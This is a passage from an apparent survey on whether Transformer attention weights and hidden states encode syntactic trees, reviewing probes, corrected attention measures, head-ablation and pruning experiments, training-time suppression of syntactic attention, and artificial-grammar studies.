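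In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce the changed weights. They also pointed out that some of the tasks hardly need attention. When they made all the weights equal, F1 on a news classification task fell only from .964 to .960, so it is unsurprising that other weights work there too. The drop was larger on the diabetes task, from .775 to .706.

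Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models to imitate the original predictions with different attention weights. They succeeded, but the new weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found for individual texts. To test whether the new weights were equally informative, they gave them to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. The table shows this network's F1 scores.

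| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Film reviews (IMDB) | Short reviews (SST) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | .404 | .863 | .812 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | .699 | .888 | .817 |
| From the original model | .753 | .905 | .824 |
| From the imitating model | .503 | .700 | .592 |

The original weights were the most useful in three tasks, so they contain information about which words matter. In a fourth task, telling two types of anemia apart, the imitating model's weights were just as useful. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can provide a plausible explanation of a model's decision, but that anyone looking for the one true explanation should be cautious.

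Much of this dispute does not affect whether syntax can be recovered from attention weights. The claims that structure is recoverable, and that attention recovers it better than a trivial rule, are about the weights a model computes, whether or not other weights would give the same output. Only the claim that the model relies on this structure depends on what happens when the weights change, and equal weights are a natural comparison for testing it. The problem that each position's vector mixes information from several words also applies to every Transformer layer after the first.

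A language model can also behave differently even when its attention weights are similar. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines a model that is told not to use a certain word. In the cases where most failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average weight of .011 when the model used the word anyway and .012 when it obeyed. The words "Do not" received .006 either way. These weights are averaged over heads, so they could hide a difference in a few specialized heads.

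### Corrected measures of attention

Several measures are designed to include what attention weights leave out. None of the papers that introduced the three main ones scored them against gold parse trees, so we have to judge how useful they are for studying syntax from how they work and from related tests.

**Norm-weighted attention.** Kobayashi and colleagues replace the weight with the length of the vector that the head actually adds:

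‖Aᵢⱼ tⱼ‖, where tⱼ = (hⱼW_V + b_V)W_O

Here hⱼ is the hidden state of word *j*, W_V and b_V produce its value vector, and W_O is the head's part of the output matrix. In the example above, the measure is .08 for the separator and .40 for "chased". It doesn't account for direction, so two long vectors pointing in opposite directions both count as large contributions even though they cancel out.

The closest test to syntax is word alignment, which means finding the German word that corresponds to each English word in a translation. Kobayashi and colleagues picked the source word with the largest weight, or the largest norm, in a translation model's attention. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with norms, compared with 28.4% and 21.0% for two standard alignment programs. However, norms helped mainly by discounting sinks such as the end-of-sentence token. Most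 methods for extracting syntax already drop special tokens, so they may gain less from norms.

Norms could also change tree scores for a reason unrelated to syntax. In BERT-base, rarer words have longer transformed vectors (the correlation between frequency rank and vector length is .75). Norms therefore favour content words over words such as "the" and "in". This bias should help when dependents point to their heads in Universal Dependencies, where the heads are usually content words. It could hurt in a decoder, where "dog" has to point back to "the". A fair test would need a baseline that also favours rare words.

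**Effective attention.** Brunner and colleagues remove the part of the weights that has no effect on the head's output. Let T be the matrix whose rows are the transformed vectors, so that the output is AT. If some change Ã in the weights gives ÃT = 0, the output stays the same. The rows of all such changes form the left null space of T, and effective attention is what remains after subtracting the projection of A onto it:

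A⊥ = A − projection of A onto the left null space of T

Suppose two words have identical transformed vectors and receive weights of .80 and .20. Moving weight from one to the other doesn't change the output, so the effective weights are .50 and .50. If all five words of the running example had the same transformed vector, as in the extreme case described earlier, every effective weight in the table would be .20 and the table would no longer show a tree.

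Real vectors are seldom identical, but if a sentence has more tokens than the vectors have dimensions, some of the vectors must be redundant. The vectors in a BERT head have 64 dimensions. Brunner and colleagues found that effective and raw attention were identical for inputs of fewer than 64 tokens and increasingly different for longer ones. The correction is therefore nearly irrelevant to most of the tree scores in earlier sections. Sentences in the English Web Treebank, for instance, average about 15 words.

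The difference between effective attention and raw attention matters more for longer texts. In BERT's middle layers, the peak in attention to the separator disappears when effective attention is used. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, also found that effective attention places less emphasis on the separator in several language tasks, and they suggest that it has more potential to show linguistic features.

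Effective weights can be negative and need not sum to 1, so they are awkward to use in methods that treat rows as probability distributions. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a variant that keeps the sum at 1. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) adds the requirement that the head itself could compute the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter had made a similar demand of Jain and Wallace.

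**Attention rollout and attention flow.** Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trace information through all the layers back to the input words. Rollout usually averages the heads in each layer, gives the residual connection half the total weight, and multiplies the layers' tables:

Â = ½A + ½I

R = Â⁽ᴸ⁾ ⋯ Â⁽²⁾Â⁽¹⁾

where I is the table in which every word gives all its weight to itself, and *L* is the number of layers. Suppose that in a two-word input "old" gives .80 to "dog" and .20 to itself, while "dog" gives .40 to "old" and .60 to itself. With the residual connection, the weight from "old" to "dog" is .40. After two such layers it is .60 × .40 + .40 × .80 = .56.

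Attention flow uses the same network but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. It computes the maximum flow from a late hidden state back to each input word. Its computation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, compared with the square for rollout.

Both measures agree with gradient-based importance scores better than raw weights do, according to *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023). But they show which input words may have influenced a late hidden state, not which words a head links. Averaging the heads also obscures the specialized ones that were best at finding objects or determiners. Abnar and Zuidema note that each head can be analysed separately, which would avoid some of these problems.

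Rollout has other weaknesses. It assumes an equal split between attention and the residual connection, but in the "cats" example the true split was much more uneven. It also ignores vector length, so a sink keeps its full weight. *AtMan* (2023) reports that an adapted version of rollout performed poorly in decoders. At highlighting the relevant words in a text, it had a mean average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method. The paper suggests that the causal mask may be partly responsible.

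### Looking for trees in the hidden states

Since attention weights leave out so much, another option is to look for trees in the hidden states. The standard method is the structural probe, which John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced in 2019. It looks for a matrix B that makes the squared distance between two words' hidden states match the number of links between them in the gold tree:

distance(*i*, *j*) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

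Squared distances suit trees because each link can have its own direction in space. In the running example, "chased" could be at (0, 0, 0, 0), "dog" at (1, 0, 0, 0), "the" at (1, 1, 0, 0), "old" at (1, 0, 1, 0) and "cats" at (0, 0, 0, 1). The squared distance between "the" and "cats" is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, which is the number of links between them, and the two numbers also match for every other pair. To parse a new sentence, the probe computes the distance between every pair of words and joins the words into the tree with the smallest total distance across its links.

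A probe on hidden states has more to work with than a probe on attention weights, because a hidden state contains both the word and its context, while the weights don't contain the words themselves. Clark and colleagues' attention probe, which also used ready-made word vectors, scored 77 UAS, and they compared this with the 80 UUAS of the structural probe, which uses hidden states. Without the word vectors, the attention probe scored only 61, as the survey *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* (2020) reports.

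Diego-Simón and colleagues also found that in sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", the noun next to the verb often caused errors in the structural probe. For dependencies nested ten levels deep, the probe did no better than distances between the raw hidden states. Overall, it was far more accurate than those raw distances or a rule based on word order.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, asked how much of the syntactic information in the hidden states an attention head could use. Their attentional probe has the same form as a head, with new query and key matrices that they trained on gold trees while leaving the model unchanged. The probability of a tree is the product of its links' weights, divided by the sum of the same product over all possible trees:

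p(tree) = ∏ wᵢⱼ over the links in the tree / sum of such products over all trees

With the invented table and "chased" as the root, the product for the correct tree is .60 × .70 × .30 × .60 = .076. The sum over all trees with that root is .188, so the correct tree has a probability of .40. Training adjusts the matrices to raise this probability.

Pimentel and colleagues estimated that an English sentence contains 31.2 bits of information about its tree. The best attentional probe extracted 28.0 bits from BERT, 27.7 from ALBERT (a smaller relative of BERT) and 25.5 from RoBERTa. The 3.2-bit shortfall for BERT means that the probe gave the correct tree about a ninth of the probability that a less restricted network gave it, on a geometric average. When they forced the query and key matrices to be identical, which makes the raw scores symmetric as in a structural probe, the best result dropped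 to 23 bits. An untrained model yielded much less, and the pattern was similar in Basque, Tamil and Turkish.

Pimentel and colleagues also put the weights from BERT's attention heads into the same formula, and none of the heads produced trees that strongly resembled the gold trees. So a head could compute most of the tree from BERT's hidden states, but no single existing head does. BERT might still spread the computation over several heads, and they leave open whether it uses the syntactic information at all. Later experiments also found that probe scores are a poor indicator of how well a model handles grammar.

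Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues (2026), in *StructLens*, avoid gold trees altogether. They compute the similarity between the hidden states of every two tokens:

similarity(*i*, *j*) = 1 / (1 + ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖)

They then link each token to the most similar token before it, which always produces a tree with the first token as its root. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, they measured the share of connected four-token groups in these trees that formed an unbroken run in the text. This share rose towards the middle layers and then fell, and shuffling the input lowered it. In checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, small runs appeared early in training and larger ones later.

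Unbroken runs are a weak sign of syntax, since a chain that links every token to the previous one gets a perfect score on this measure. Shuffling destroys word associations and familiar phrases as well as grammar. Sakajo and colleagues aimed to describe the model's own organization rather than match linguists' trees, and their rule makes a perfect match impossible for many sentences. In "the old dog chased cats", "old" can only link to "the", when it should link to "dog", so the tree can contain at most three of the four gold dependencies even when direction is ignored.

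## Disabling the heads that look syntactic

A tree in a model's attention weights or hidden states could be a by-product of training and have no effect on the output. So testing the third claim, that the model relies on the tree, requires changing the model.

### Ways to change a head

The simplest method is to zero a head by multiplying its output by 0. This removes everything the head adds to the hidden states, including information unrelated to the pattern in its weights. Flattening instead makes the weights in each row equal, so the head still moves information but no longer favors some words over others. In the extreme case described earlier, where all the words have the same value vector, flattening the head changes nothing, while zeroing it removes its contribution to every word. Flattening is therefore the better test of whether the pattern in the weights matters.

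Both methods can mislead because they change a model that is already trained. Later layers have learned to work with the head's usual output and may fail on unfamiliar input, even if the model could have learned to do without the head. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* compares such a head to a human tailbone, a leftover that other parts have grown around. The methods can also underestimate a head's importance, since disabling one of two heads that do the same work may change nothing.

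Two slower methods let the model adapt. Pruning removes heads while training continues, which shows which heads the model doesn't need. Suppressing an attention pattern from the start of training shows whether the model can learn grammar without it.

### What a fair test needs

Disabling a hundred heads usually hurts the model's performance somewhat, regardless of their function, so the basic control is to disable the same number of randomly chosen heads, preferably from the same layers.

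Attention sinks need a control too. Flattening a whole row in a decoder would spread the first token's large weight over the other words, and the head would then add a lot of information that it normally keeps out. Sashida and colleagues avoid this by leaving the first token's weight alone and dividing the rest equally. With positions counted from 0, the new weights are

A′ᵢ₀ = Aᵢ₀ and A′ᵢⱼ = (1 − Aᵢ₀)/*i*, for *j* from 1 to *i*

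Suppose that in a decoder head "cats" gives .50 to "the", .35 to "chased" and .05 each to "old", "dog" and itself. After flattening, "the" still gets .50 and the other four words get .125 each.

The task should isolate grammar, and the usual choice is BLiMP, a 2020 benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs generated from templates. One sentence in each pair is acceptable, and the other differs in a single grammatical respect. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "The guests who conceal every waiter donate", paired with the same sentence ending in "donates". A model that matches the verb to the nearest noun will get this pair wrong. The score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

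LAMBADA, from 2016, instead tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage when doing so requires context beyond the final sentence. Many wrong answers would be grammatical.

Even a drop on BLiMP can come from general damage to the model. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) reports that switching off internal features associated with ungrammatical sentences made such sentences more probable, and had a larger effect than switching off random features. But it usually affected well-formed sentences too, often by a similar amount.

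Turning a head up instead of off partly avoids this problem, since damaging a model is unlikely to improve its performance. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports such a test on three heads in Pythia 1B, a small open decoder. The heads help with filler-gap dependencies, such as the link between "what" and the missing object in "what the dog chased". When the researchers multiplied the heads' activations by more than 1, accuracy on BLiMP's filler-gap pairs rose or, where it was already near the maximum, stayed the same. Performance also improved on HANS, which tests whether a model follows sentence structure when judging if one sentence implies another. The heads may therefore help with hierarchical links more generally.

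### Flattening heads in three decoders

Sashida and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 XL, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B by their alignment scores, first for *obl* (the link between "sat" and "chair" in "He sat on the chair") and then for *obl+case* (the path between "sat" and "on"). They flattened the top 10% of heads in each ranking (120 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL), and then both sets together. The table shows how many percentage points GPT-2 XL's accuracy dropped.

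| Heads flattened | BLiMP | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% for *obl* | 1.35 | 4.70 |
| Top 10% for *obl+case* | 4.81 | 25.17 |
| Both sets | 7.11 | 32.99 |

Each of these drops was larger than the drop from disabling the same number of random heads. The other two models showed the same pattern, except that in Llama 3 8B the difference from random heads was smaller on LAMBADA.

Sashida and colleagues repeated the experiment for the other eight pairings of a dependency with a path. Seven gave similar results. The exception was *parataxis*, a loose link between clauses, like the one connecting "go" and "amazing" in "Just go here, it's simply amazing". For this relation, flattening the chosen heads did no more harm than flattening random ones. They suggest that the label covers too many different constructions for any head to track consistently. The alignment scores fit this explanation, since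 *parataxis* had the lowest score of the nine single dependencies in all three decoders, at 17% to 20%. If no head tracks a relation well, choosing the heads that rank highest for it should be little better than choosing at random.

This is direct evidence that the models rely on the attention patterns of these heads, but it is less clear that they use them for syntax. Flattening the *obl+case* heads lowered GPT-2 XL's score by 4.81 points on BLiMP and about 25 points on LAMBADA, a word-prediction task. The two scales differ, because a model that guesses still scores 50% on BLiMP but close to zero on LAMBADA. If GPT-2 XL starts at about 80% on BLiMP, its drop there is a sixth of the way down to guessing. Still, the size of the LAMBADA drop suggests that these heads do much more than separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

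A head could both track grammatical links and help predict words. *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) examines what heads in the decoder InternLM2-1.8B add to the model's output. When some heads attend to a word, they raise the scores of words that depend on it, so attention to "pen" makes "nice" more likely if "nice pen" came earlier. The researchers used an index of how strongly a head favours the dependent over other earlier words. The best heads scored close to .3 for subjects and objects, compared with less than .1 when an arbitrary word took the dependent's place. Such a head uses a grammatical link to predict words, so disabling the head would hurt both tasks.

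Position is another possible explanation. In nearly half of the *obl+case* pairs, the two words are adjacent, and Sashida and colleagues included these pairs when they ranked the heads for flattening. The top 10% may therefore contain many heads that simply attend to the previous word, and a model can need such heads for reasons unrelated to prepositional phrases. That could also explain why the *obl+case* heads mattered more than the *obl* heads. Flattening the 120 heads that best follow a "previous word" rule would test this.

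The random heads were also an imperfect match, because they came from all layers, while the top-ranked heads in GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-8B cluster in the shallower layers. Disabling the combined set has a larger effect than disabling either kind of head alone, but it also removes more heads, so the result doesn't show that the two kinds complement each other.

### Why single heads matter less in larger models

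In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) used stricter controls, though they studied word meaning rather than syntax. They looked for heads that link an ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning, such as "lamb" to "marinated" or "friendly". They set these heads' query and key matrices to zero, so that the attention weights no longer depended on the words. For comparison, they did the same to other heads in the same layers.

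Rivière and Trott measured how much of the variation in human judgements of word meaning the model's vectors could explain. In Pythia-14M, the intact model explained 15%, and disabling two heads lowered this by about 3 percentage points more than disabling the control heads did. In Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads instead of 24, disabling six heads lowered it by only 0.1 points more than disabling the control heads did. They suggest that several heads in the larger model do overlapping work.

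They also checked whether the heads were just attending to the previous word by inserting a phrase, as in "friendly sort of lamb". One of the two heads in Pythia-14M still attended to "friendly", but the other switched to "of". The same test would be easy to run on the syntactic heads of current decoders.

Factors other than model size also matter. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) examines individual units, rather than heads, in seven language models. Disabling the 1% of units that responded most to a grammatical phenomenon lowered BLiMP accuracy by 20.91% in a Gemma model and 12.72% in a Mistral model, but by only 0.76% in a DeepSeek model. A result from one model, such as the 7.11 points in GPT-2 XL, may not hold for other models.

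### Pruning and averaging

The idea that models depend on their syntactic heads goes back to Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*. They trained models with 48 encoder heads each to translate English into Russian, German and French, and sorted the important heads by function. A head was positional if its largest weight fell on the same relative position, in practice the next or previous word, at least 90% of the time. A head was syntactic if it found a grammatical relation with an accuracy at least 10% above that of a rule that always chose the word at the best fixed distance. In a model trained on film subtitles, one head found the verb for a given object 84% of the time, compared with 46% for the fixed-distance rule. A third kind of head attended to the rarest words in the sentence.

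To prune the English–Russian models, they multiplied each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 and continued training with a penalty for open gates:

loss = translation loss + λ Σ P(gate of head *h* is open), summed over all heads

A larger λ closes more gates. Nearly every gate ended up fully open or fully closed, so the heads with closed gates could be removed. Voita and colleagues removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads from a model trained mostly on news and similar text, and its BLEU score fell by 0.15. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. Removing 44 heads from the subtitle model lowered its score by 0.25. Positional and syntactic heads were among the last removed, and a version with 17 heads still performed every function they had identified.

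As pruning removed more heads, some positional heads began to track syntactic relations too. This is good evidence that syntactic attention is useful for translation, because training moved it to the surviving heads instead of dropping it. Because heads can change roles in this way, a pruned model is weak evidence of what a particular head did before pruning. Positional heads are important too, which is another reason to compare syntactic heads with them as well as with random ones.

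Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) went further in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* and replaced attention weights with averages over many inputs, which did not make the models much worse. These averages are the same for every sentence, so they can capture a general pattern such as attending to the previous word, but not the syntactic tree of a particular sentence. So either the tasks needed little syntax from attention, or other parts of the model made up for the loss. BLiMP-style sentence pairs with distracting nouns would be a harder test of the same replacement.

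### Syntactic attention during training

For *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Angelica Chen and four co-authors trained BERT-base models from scratch. At each checkpoint, they extracted dependencies using the best attention head for each relation and computed the UAS.

The training loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps in all three runs. Syntactic attention appeared abruptly at the start of this drop, when the UAS rose sharply and then levelled off. Accuracy on BLiMP rose soon afterwards. This order suggests that grammatical ability builds on syntactic attention, but both could also depend on something else the model learned at that time.

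The researchers therefore added a term to the loss:

loss = ordinary loss + λ Σ γ(*i*, *j*), over all pairs of words in a dependency

Here γ is the largest attention weight between the two words. For the invented table, the sum is 2.20, the total weight of the four correct links. A positive λ penalizes attention along dependencies, and a negative λ rewards it. The dependencies came from an automatic parser. The table below shows the results after 100,000 steps. A lower loss is better, and GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks.

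| Syntactic attention | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | .74 | .74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | .69 | .67 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | .59 | .74 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | .74 | .75 |

Suppression lowered accuracy on BLiMP by 7 points, to .67, and the abrupt rise in grammatical ability did not occur. This is stronger evidence that BERT relies on syntactic attention than disabling heads in a finished model provides, because BERT could learn another solution during training. It did learn a partial one, since .67 is still well above chance.

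It is uncertain how much of the damage is specific to syntax, since the loss and the GLUE score also got worse. Many dependencies join neighbours or words that often occur together, so the penalty also discourages attention that would help even a model with no grammar. A run that penalized equal amounts of attention between unrelated words at the same distances would help to separate the syntactic damage from the rest.

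Encouraging syntactic attention left BLiMP unchanged and seriously harmed everything else. Among normally trained models with different random seeds, those with more syntactic attention were not better at grammar. The researchers suggest that syntactic attention competes with another strategy, which appears at about 6,000 steps when they suppress syntactic attention. Suppressing it briefly seemed to help the model learn both strategies, although the benefit was no longer significant after longer training. When they suppressed it for too long, the jump in UAS never happened, even after they removed the penalty.

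### The share of the feed-forward networks

Attention is only half of each layer. Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, compared its role with that of the feed-forward networks, or MLP blocks, in an 8-billion-parameter model. The task was to transform sentences, for example from "The scientist discovered the formula" to "The formula was discovered by the scientist". They zeroed one attention head or one MLP block at a time and measured how much the probability of the correct next token fell:

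contribution = p(correct token, intact model) − p(correct token, component zeroed)

MLP blocks accounted for 65% of the total contribution and attention for 35%. Several heads contributed to each transformation, and none was essential. Decoding the hidden states directly gave the correct token a probability near zero before layer 20 of 32.

These percentages probably understate the role of attention. Zeroing heads one at a time misses any work that two heads share, and the model has far more heads than MLP blocks. Because an MLP block processes each token separately, it can only turn "discovered" into a passive with the right subject if attention has already brought in information about the other words. Still, the experiment shows that much of the computation happens where attention weights cannot reveal it. Rewriting a sentence on request is also an unusual task, and the balance between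 attention and MLP blocks may be different when a model only reads a sentence.

### Tree scores and grammatical ability

If models use the trees that researchers extract from them, models with more accurate trees might do better on grammar. Agarwal and colleagues tested this on 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of probe on the hidden states, including the structural probe, and compared each model's tree score with its BLiMP accuracy.

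None of the three scores predicted overall accuracy. The structural probe's score fit best, but it explained about 5% of the variation between models and was not statistically significant. Of BLiMP's 13 grammatical phenomena, only anaphor agreement (choosing between "themselves" and "herself", for example) showed a significant relationship. Agarwal and colleagues doubt even this result, because a control probe trained to recover similarities in word meaning, with no information about trees, predicted accuracy on irregular word forms.

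They then looked at the one link that should decide the answer, such as the link from "guests" to "donate" in the example above. In three of the four difficult sets they examined, the probe's success at finding this link matched the model's success at choosing the right sentence only 40% to 60% of the time for most models. Chance would produce about the same agreement. If the probe and the model were each right 70% of the time, independently of one another, they would both be right or both be wrong in 58% of cases.

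The models' overall BLiMP scores are close together, mostly around 80%, and a weak relationship would be hard to detect with only 32 models. But the comparison of individual sentences doesn't have this problem, and it didn't find a relationship either. The study used hidden states rather than attention weights, but its results are still a reason not to treat a high tree score from either source as a measure of how well a model handles grammar.

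### Moving a paragraph break without changing the words

All of these experiments alter the model. Another approach is to leave a trained model intact and alter the structure of its input, but changing a sentence's tree normally means changing its words. *Paragraph Boundaries Are Not White Space* (Xiang, 2026) avoids this by working with paragraphs, since five sentences in a fixed order can be divided into paragraphs in 16 ways.

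Xiang trained small decoders with 8 layers of 8 heads on Wikipedia articles, web text and Python code. The models gave each token three position numbers, for its paragraph, its sentence within the paragraph and its place within the sentence, whereas ordinary Transformers number tokens from start to finish. Changing only the paragraph number moves a boundary without moving any words.

In "This is what I love. You are the reason", starting a new paragraph at the second sentence cut the attention from "You" to the first sentence by a factor of about 22. In each of the three collections, artificial paragraph breaks had on average at least as large an effect as real ones, and merging two paragraphs had the opposite effect.

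The models also used this information to predict words. When Xiang replaced the true paragraph numbers with evenly spaced breaks, the loss on Wikipedia text rose from 5.41 to 5.48. Random breaks raised it to 5.56, and giving every token the same paragraph number raised it to 5.76. The order was the same for web text and code.

However, attention can also drop across a boundary that reflects no real structure. Xiang trained other models with random paragraph numbers, which changed at every training step, and their attention still dropped across these boundaries. The table shows the largest drop for words the same distance apart, converted from Xiang's logarithmic scale.

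| Text | True paragraphs | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Python code | 54% | 21% |
| Wikipedia | 38% | 20% |
| Web text | 26% | 28% |

True paragraphs had a clearly larger effect in code and Wikipedia articles but not in web text. Without the random models, the 26% for web text would have looked like evidence that attention follows paragraph structure. Xiang's models also receive the hierarchy in their input, whereas an ordinary language model must infer a sentence's tree from its words.

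## Artificial grammars, where the true tree is known

With English sentences, researchers have to compare a model's tree with one that annotators drew partly by convention, and grammar is hard to separate from word association. Artificial languages avoid both problems because a program builds each string from a known tree, using symbols that have no meaning. The rules also determine which tokens can come next and how often, so researchers can check whether a model has mastered the language. They can then ask whether the tree has to appear in such a model's attention weights.

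### Grammars and brackets

A context-free grammar is a set of rules for replacing one symbol with a sequence of others. These rules generate the running example:

- sentence → noun-phrase verb-phrase
- noun-phrase → the old dog, *or* cats
- verb-phrase → chased noun-phrase

Applying the rules to "sentence" until only words remain produces "the old dog chased cats" or one of three other sentences. The tree is the record of what each symbol became.

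Dyck languages are simpler. They consist of balanced brackets of one or more types, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. Each pair of brackets encloses a constituent. To predict which closing bracket can come next, a model needs only the type of the most recent unmatched opening bracket. Programs usually track this with a stack, a list from which they always remove the newest item. Most experiments limit how deeply the brackets can nest.

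### Attention between the ends of phrases

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, designed grammars that are much harder to parse than English. In the main family, the trees have seven levels, with three possible symbols at each level below the root. Every symbol splits into two or three symbols of the next level, so a string can have up to 3⁶ = 729 tokens. In the hardest grammar, the median length is 247 tokens.

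Because the grammars use only three different tokens, phrases are easy to confuse. In one grammar, symbol 8 can become "3 3 1" or "1 2", and symbol 9 can become "3 3". The tokens "3 3 1" could therefore be one phrase, or the phrase "3 3" followed by the start of "1 2", and only the surrounding tokens show which.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained decoders with the architecture of GPT-2 small on 4.9 billion tokens. Given the first 50 tokens of a new string, the models could usually complete it without breaking the grammar's rules. Memorization cannot explain this, since the hardest grammar probably generates more than 10⁸⁰ strings.

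The textbook way to parse such strings is dynamic programming, as in the CKY chart search. The algorithm collects facts of the form (*i*, *j*, *a*), meaning that tokens *i*+1 to *j* can form a phrase of type *a*. If the grammar has a rule *a* → *b c*, then

(*k*, *i*, *b*) and (*i*, *j*, *c*) together give (*k*, *j*, *a*)

In the running example, (0, 3, noun-phrase) and (3, 5, verb-phrase) give (0, 5, sentence).

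Allen-Zhu and Li used probes and found that the models store a phrase's type at or next to its last token. To combine two neighbouring phrases, a model then has to move information from the last token of the first phrase to the last token of the second. In the running example, "cats" would have to attend to "dog".

Most of the variation in the attention weights came from the distance between tokens, so the researchers first removed its effect. For each head, they computed the average weight at every distance and subtracted it:

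Bᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ − average weight at distance *i* − *j*

If a head gives the token eight places back an average of .05 of its attention, but .20 in one case, B is .15 in that case. On average, B was highest when the token receiving the attention ended a phrase, and it fell sharply one position to either side. It was also highest when both tokens ended phrases, and when the two phrase ends were as close together in the tree as possible. Dynamic programming needs exactly these links. A general preference for nearby tokens cannot produce them, because B subtracts the head's average attention at each distance.

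The extraction methods described earlier could easily miss this pattern. In the running example, a link from "cats" to "dog" is not a dependency and crosses the boundary between the two main phrases. Zeng and Xiong's method, which cuts a sentence where the least attention crosses, would avoid cutting there. A model could therefore follow the tree closely in this way and still get a low tree score.

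Allen-Zhu and Li also trained a model whose attention weights do not depend on the string's content, so they cannot follow its tree. Each layer has eight heads, and head *h* always spreads its weight evenly over the previous 2*ʰ* − 1 tokens. The table compares this model with others on the hardest grammar. The first five rows show how accurately a linear probe on the last layer's hidden states identifies the phrases that each token belongs to. The last row shows how far a model's next-token probabilities are from the true ones (the KL divergence, where 0 is perfect).

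| | GPT-2 | GPT-2 with rotary positions | Uniform attention | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest phrases | 100% | 100% | 100% | 71.3% |
| Next level up | 97.6% | 97.7% | 98.2% | 49.9% |
| Middle level | 94.3% | 95.2% | 95.8% | 44.6% |
| Next level up | 88.4% | 93.3% | 93.2% | 59.1% |
| Largest phrases | 85.9% | 94.2% | 93.5% | 68.6% |
| Distance from true probabilities | .0046 | .0006 | .0011 | – |

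Rotary positions make attention scores depend on the distance between two tokens, whereas the original GPT-2 numbers positions from the start of the text. The uniform model's attention weights contain no information about any particular string, yet it predicts better than the original GPT-2, and its hidden states reveal the tree about as well as the rotary model's.

The comparison is imperfect because Allen-Zhu and Li trained each model only once, and the uniform model has a slightly different shape, with fewer heads and longer hidden states. But it shows that even a very ambiguous grammar doesn't require attention that follows phrase boundaries. In the published version of the paper, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) call uniform attention "surprisingly effective", but still regard the boundary pattern as evidence that ordinary GPT models work in a way that resembles dynamic programming. The pattern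 shows what these models tend to learn, but the researchers did not disable the heads to test whether the models need it.

### Levels of the tree and layers of the model

A different kind of control keeps the model the same and removes structure from the data. Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) did this in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, using strings of 16 tokens, each generated from a tree with four levels of binary branching. A setting *k* removes the upper part of the hierarchy by generating the symbols at level *k* independently of each other, given the root. Tokens are then strongly linked only within blocks of 2⁴⁻ᵏ tokens.

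They trained an encoder with four layers, one for each level, to guess a masked token, and averaged its attention weights over 10,000 strings. At *k* = 4, where no blocks remain, the weights were nearly uniform. At *k* = 3, where the tokens come in pairs, attention concentrated on nearest neighbours. As they restored more levels, attention formed larger blocks that roughly matched those in the data. With the full tree, attention covered larger blocks in each successive layer, as if the model first combined pairs, then pairs of pairs.

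The probe results were consistent with this. Probes could use a token's hidden state at a given layer to identify the symbols above it up to about the same level of the tree, but were less accurate for higher levels. The model also learned the levels in order during training, starting with the smallest blocks. Its predictions closely matched those of belief propagation, an exact algorithm that passes probabilities up and down the tree.

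Because only the data changed, the attention patterns must reflect the structure of the language. But the tree had the same shape for every string, so a model could produce these patterns by attending to fixed positions, and a researcher could recover every tree perfectly without looking at the model. The experiment therefore supports the claim that structure can be recovered from attention, but it cannot show that attention recovers trees better than a rule that always predicts the same tree shape.

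When the tree's shape varies between strings, the evidence comes mainly from hidden states. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, used grammars in which every symbol can split into two or three. Even three levels give 1,872 tree shapes. Parley trained decoders to predict the last token of a string, then tested them on strings in which every symbol splits into three. About one in 8,000 of the varied training strings has this shape. The loss fell in stages, and Parley matched each stage to a level of the hidden tree. Probes showed that early in training the models used only neighbouring tokens and their own first few layers. Later, the most abstract information about the tree appeared in the middle layers, and the second half of the model refined the prediction.

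*How Transformers Represent Hierarchies* (ICML 2026) describes a similar "local-to-global mechanism", in which early layers collect local patterns and later layers combine them into a compact summary for predicting the next token. This description is also based on probing, which showed that the hidden states contain the information used by classical parsing algorithms. Such findings are compatible with tree-like attention but don't imply it, as Allen-Zhu and Li's uniform model shows.

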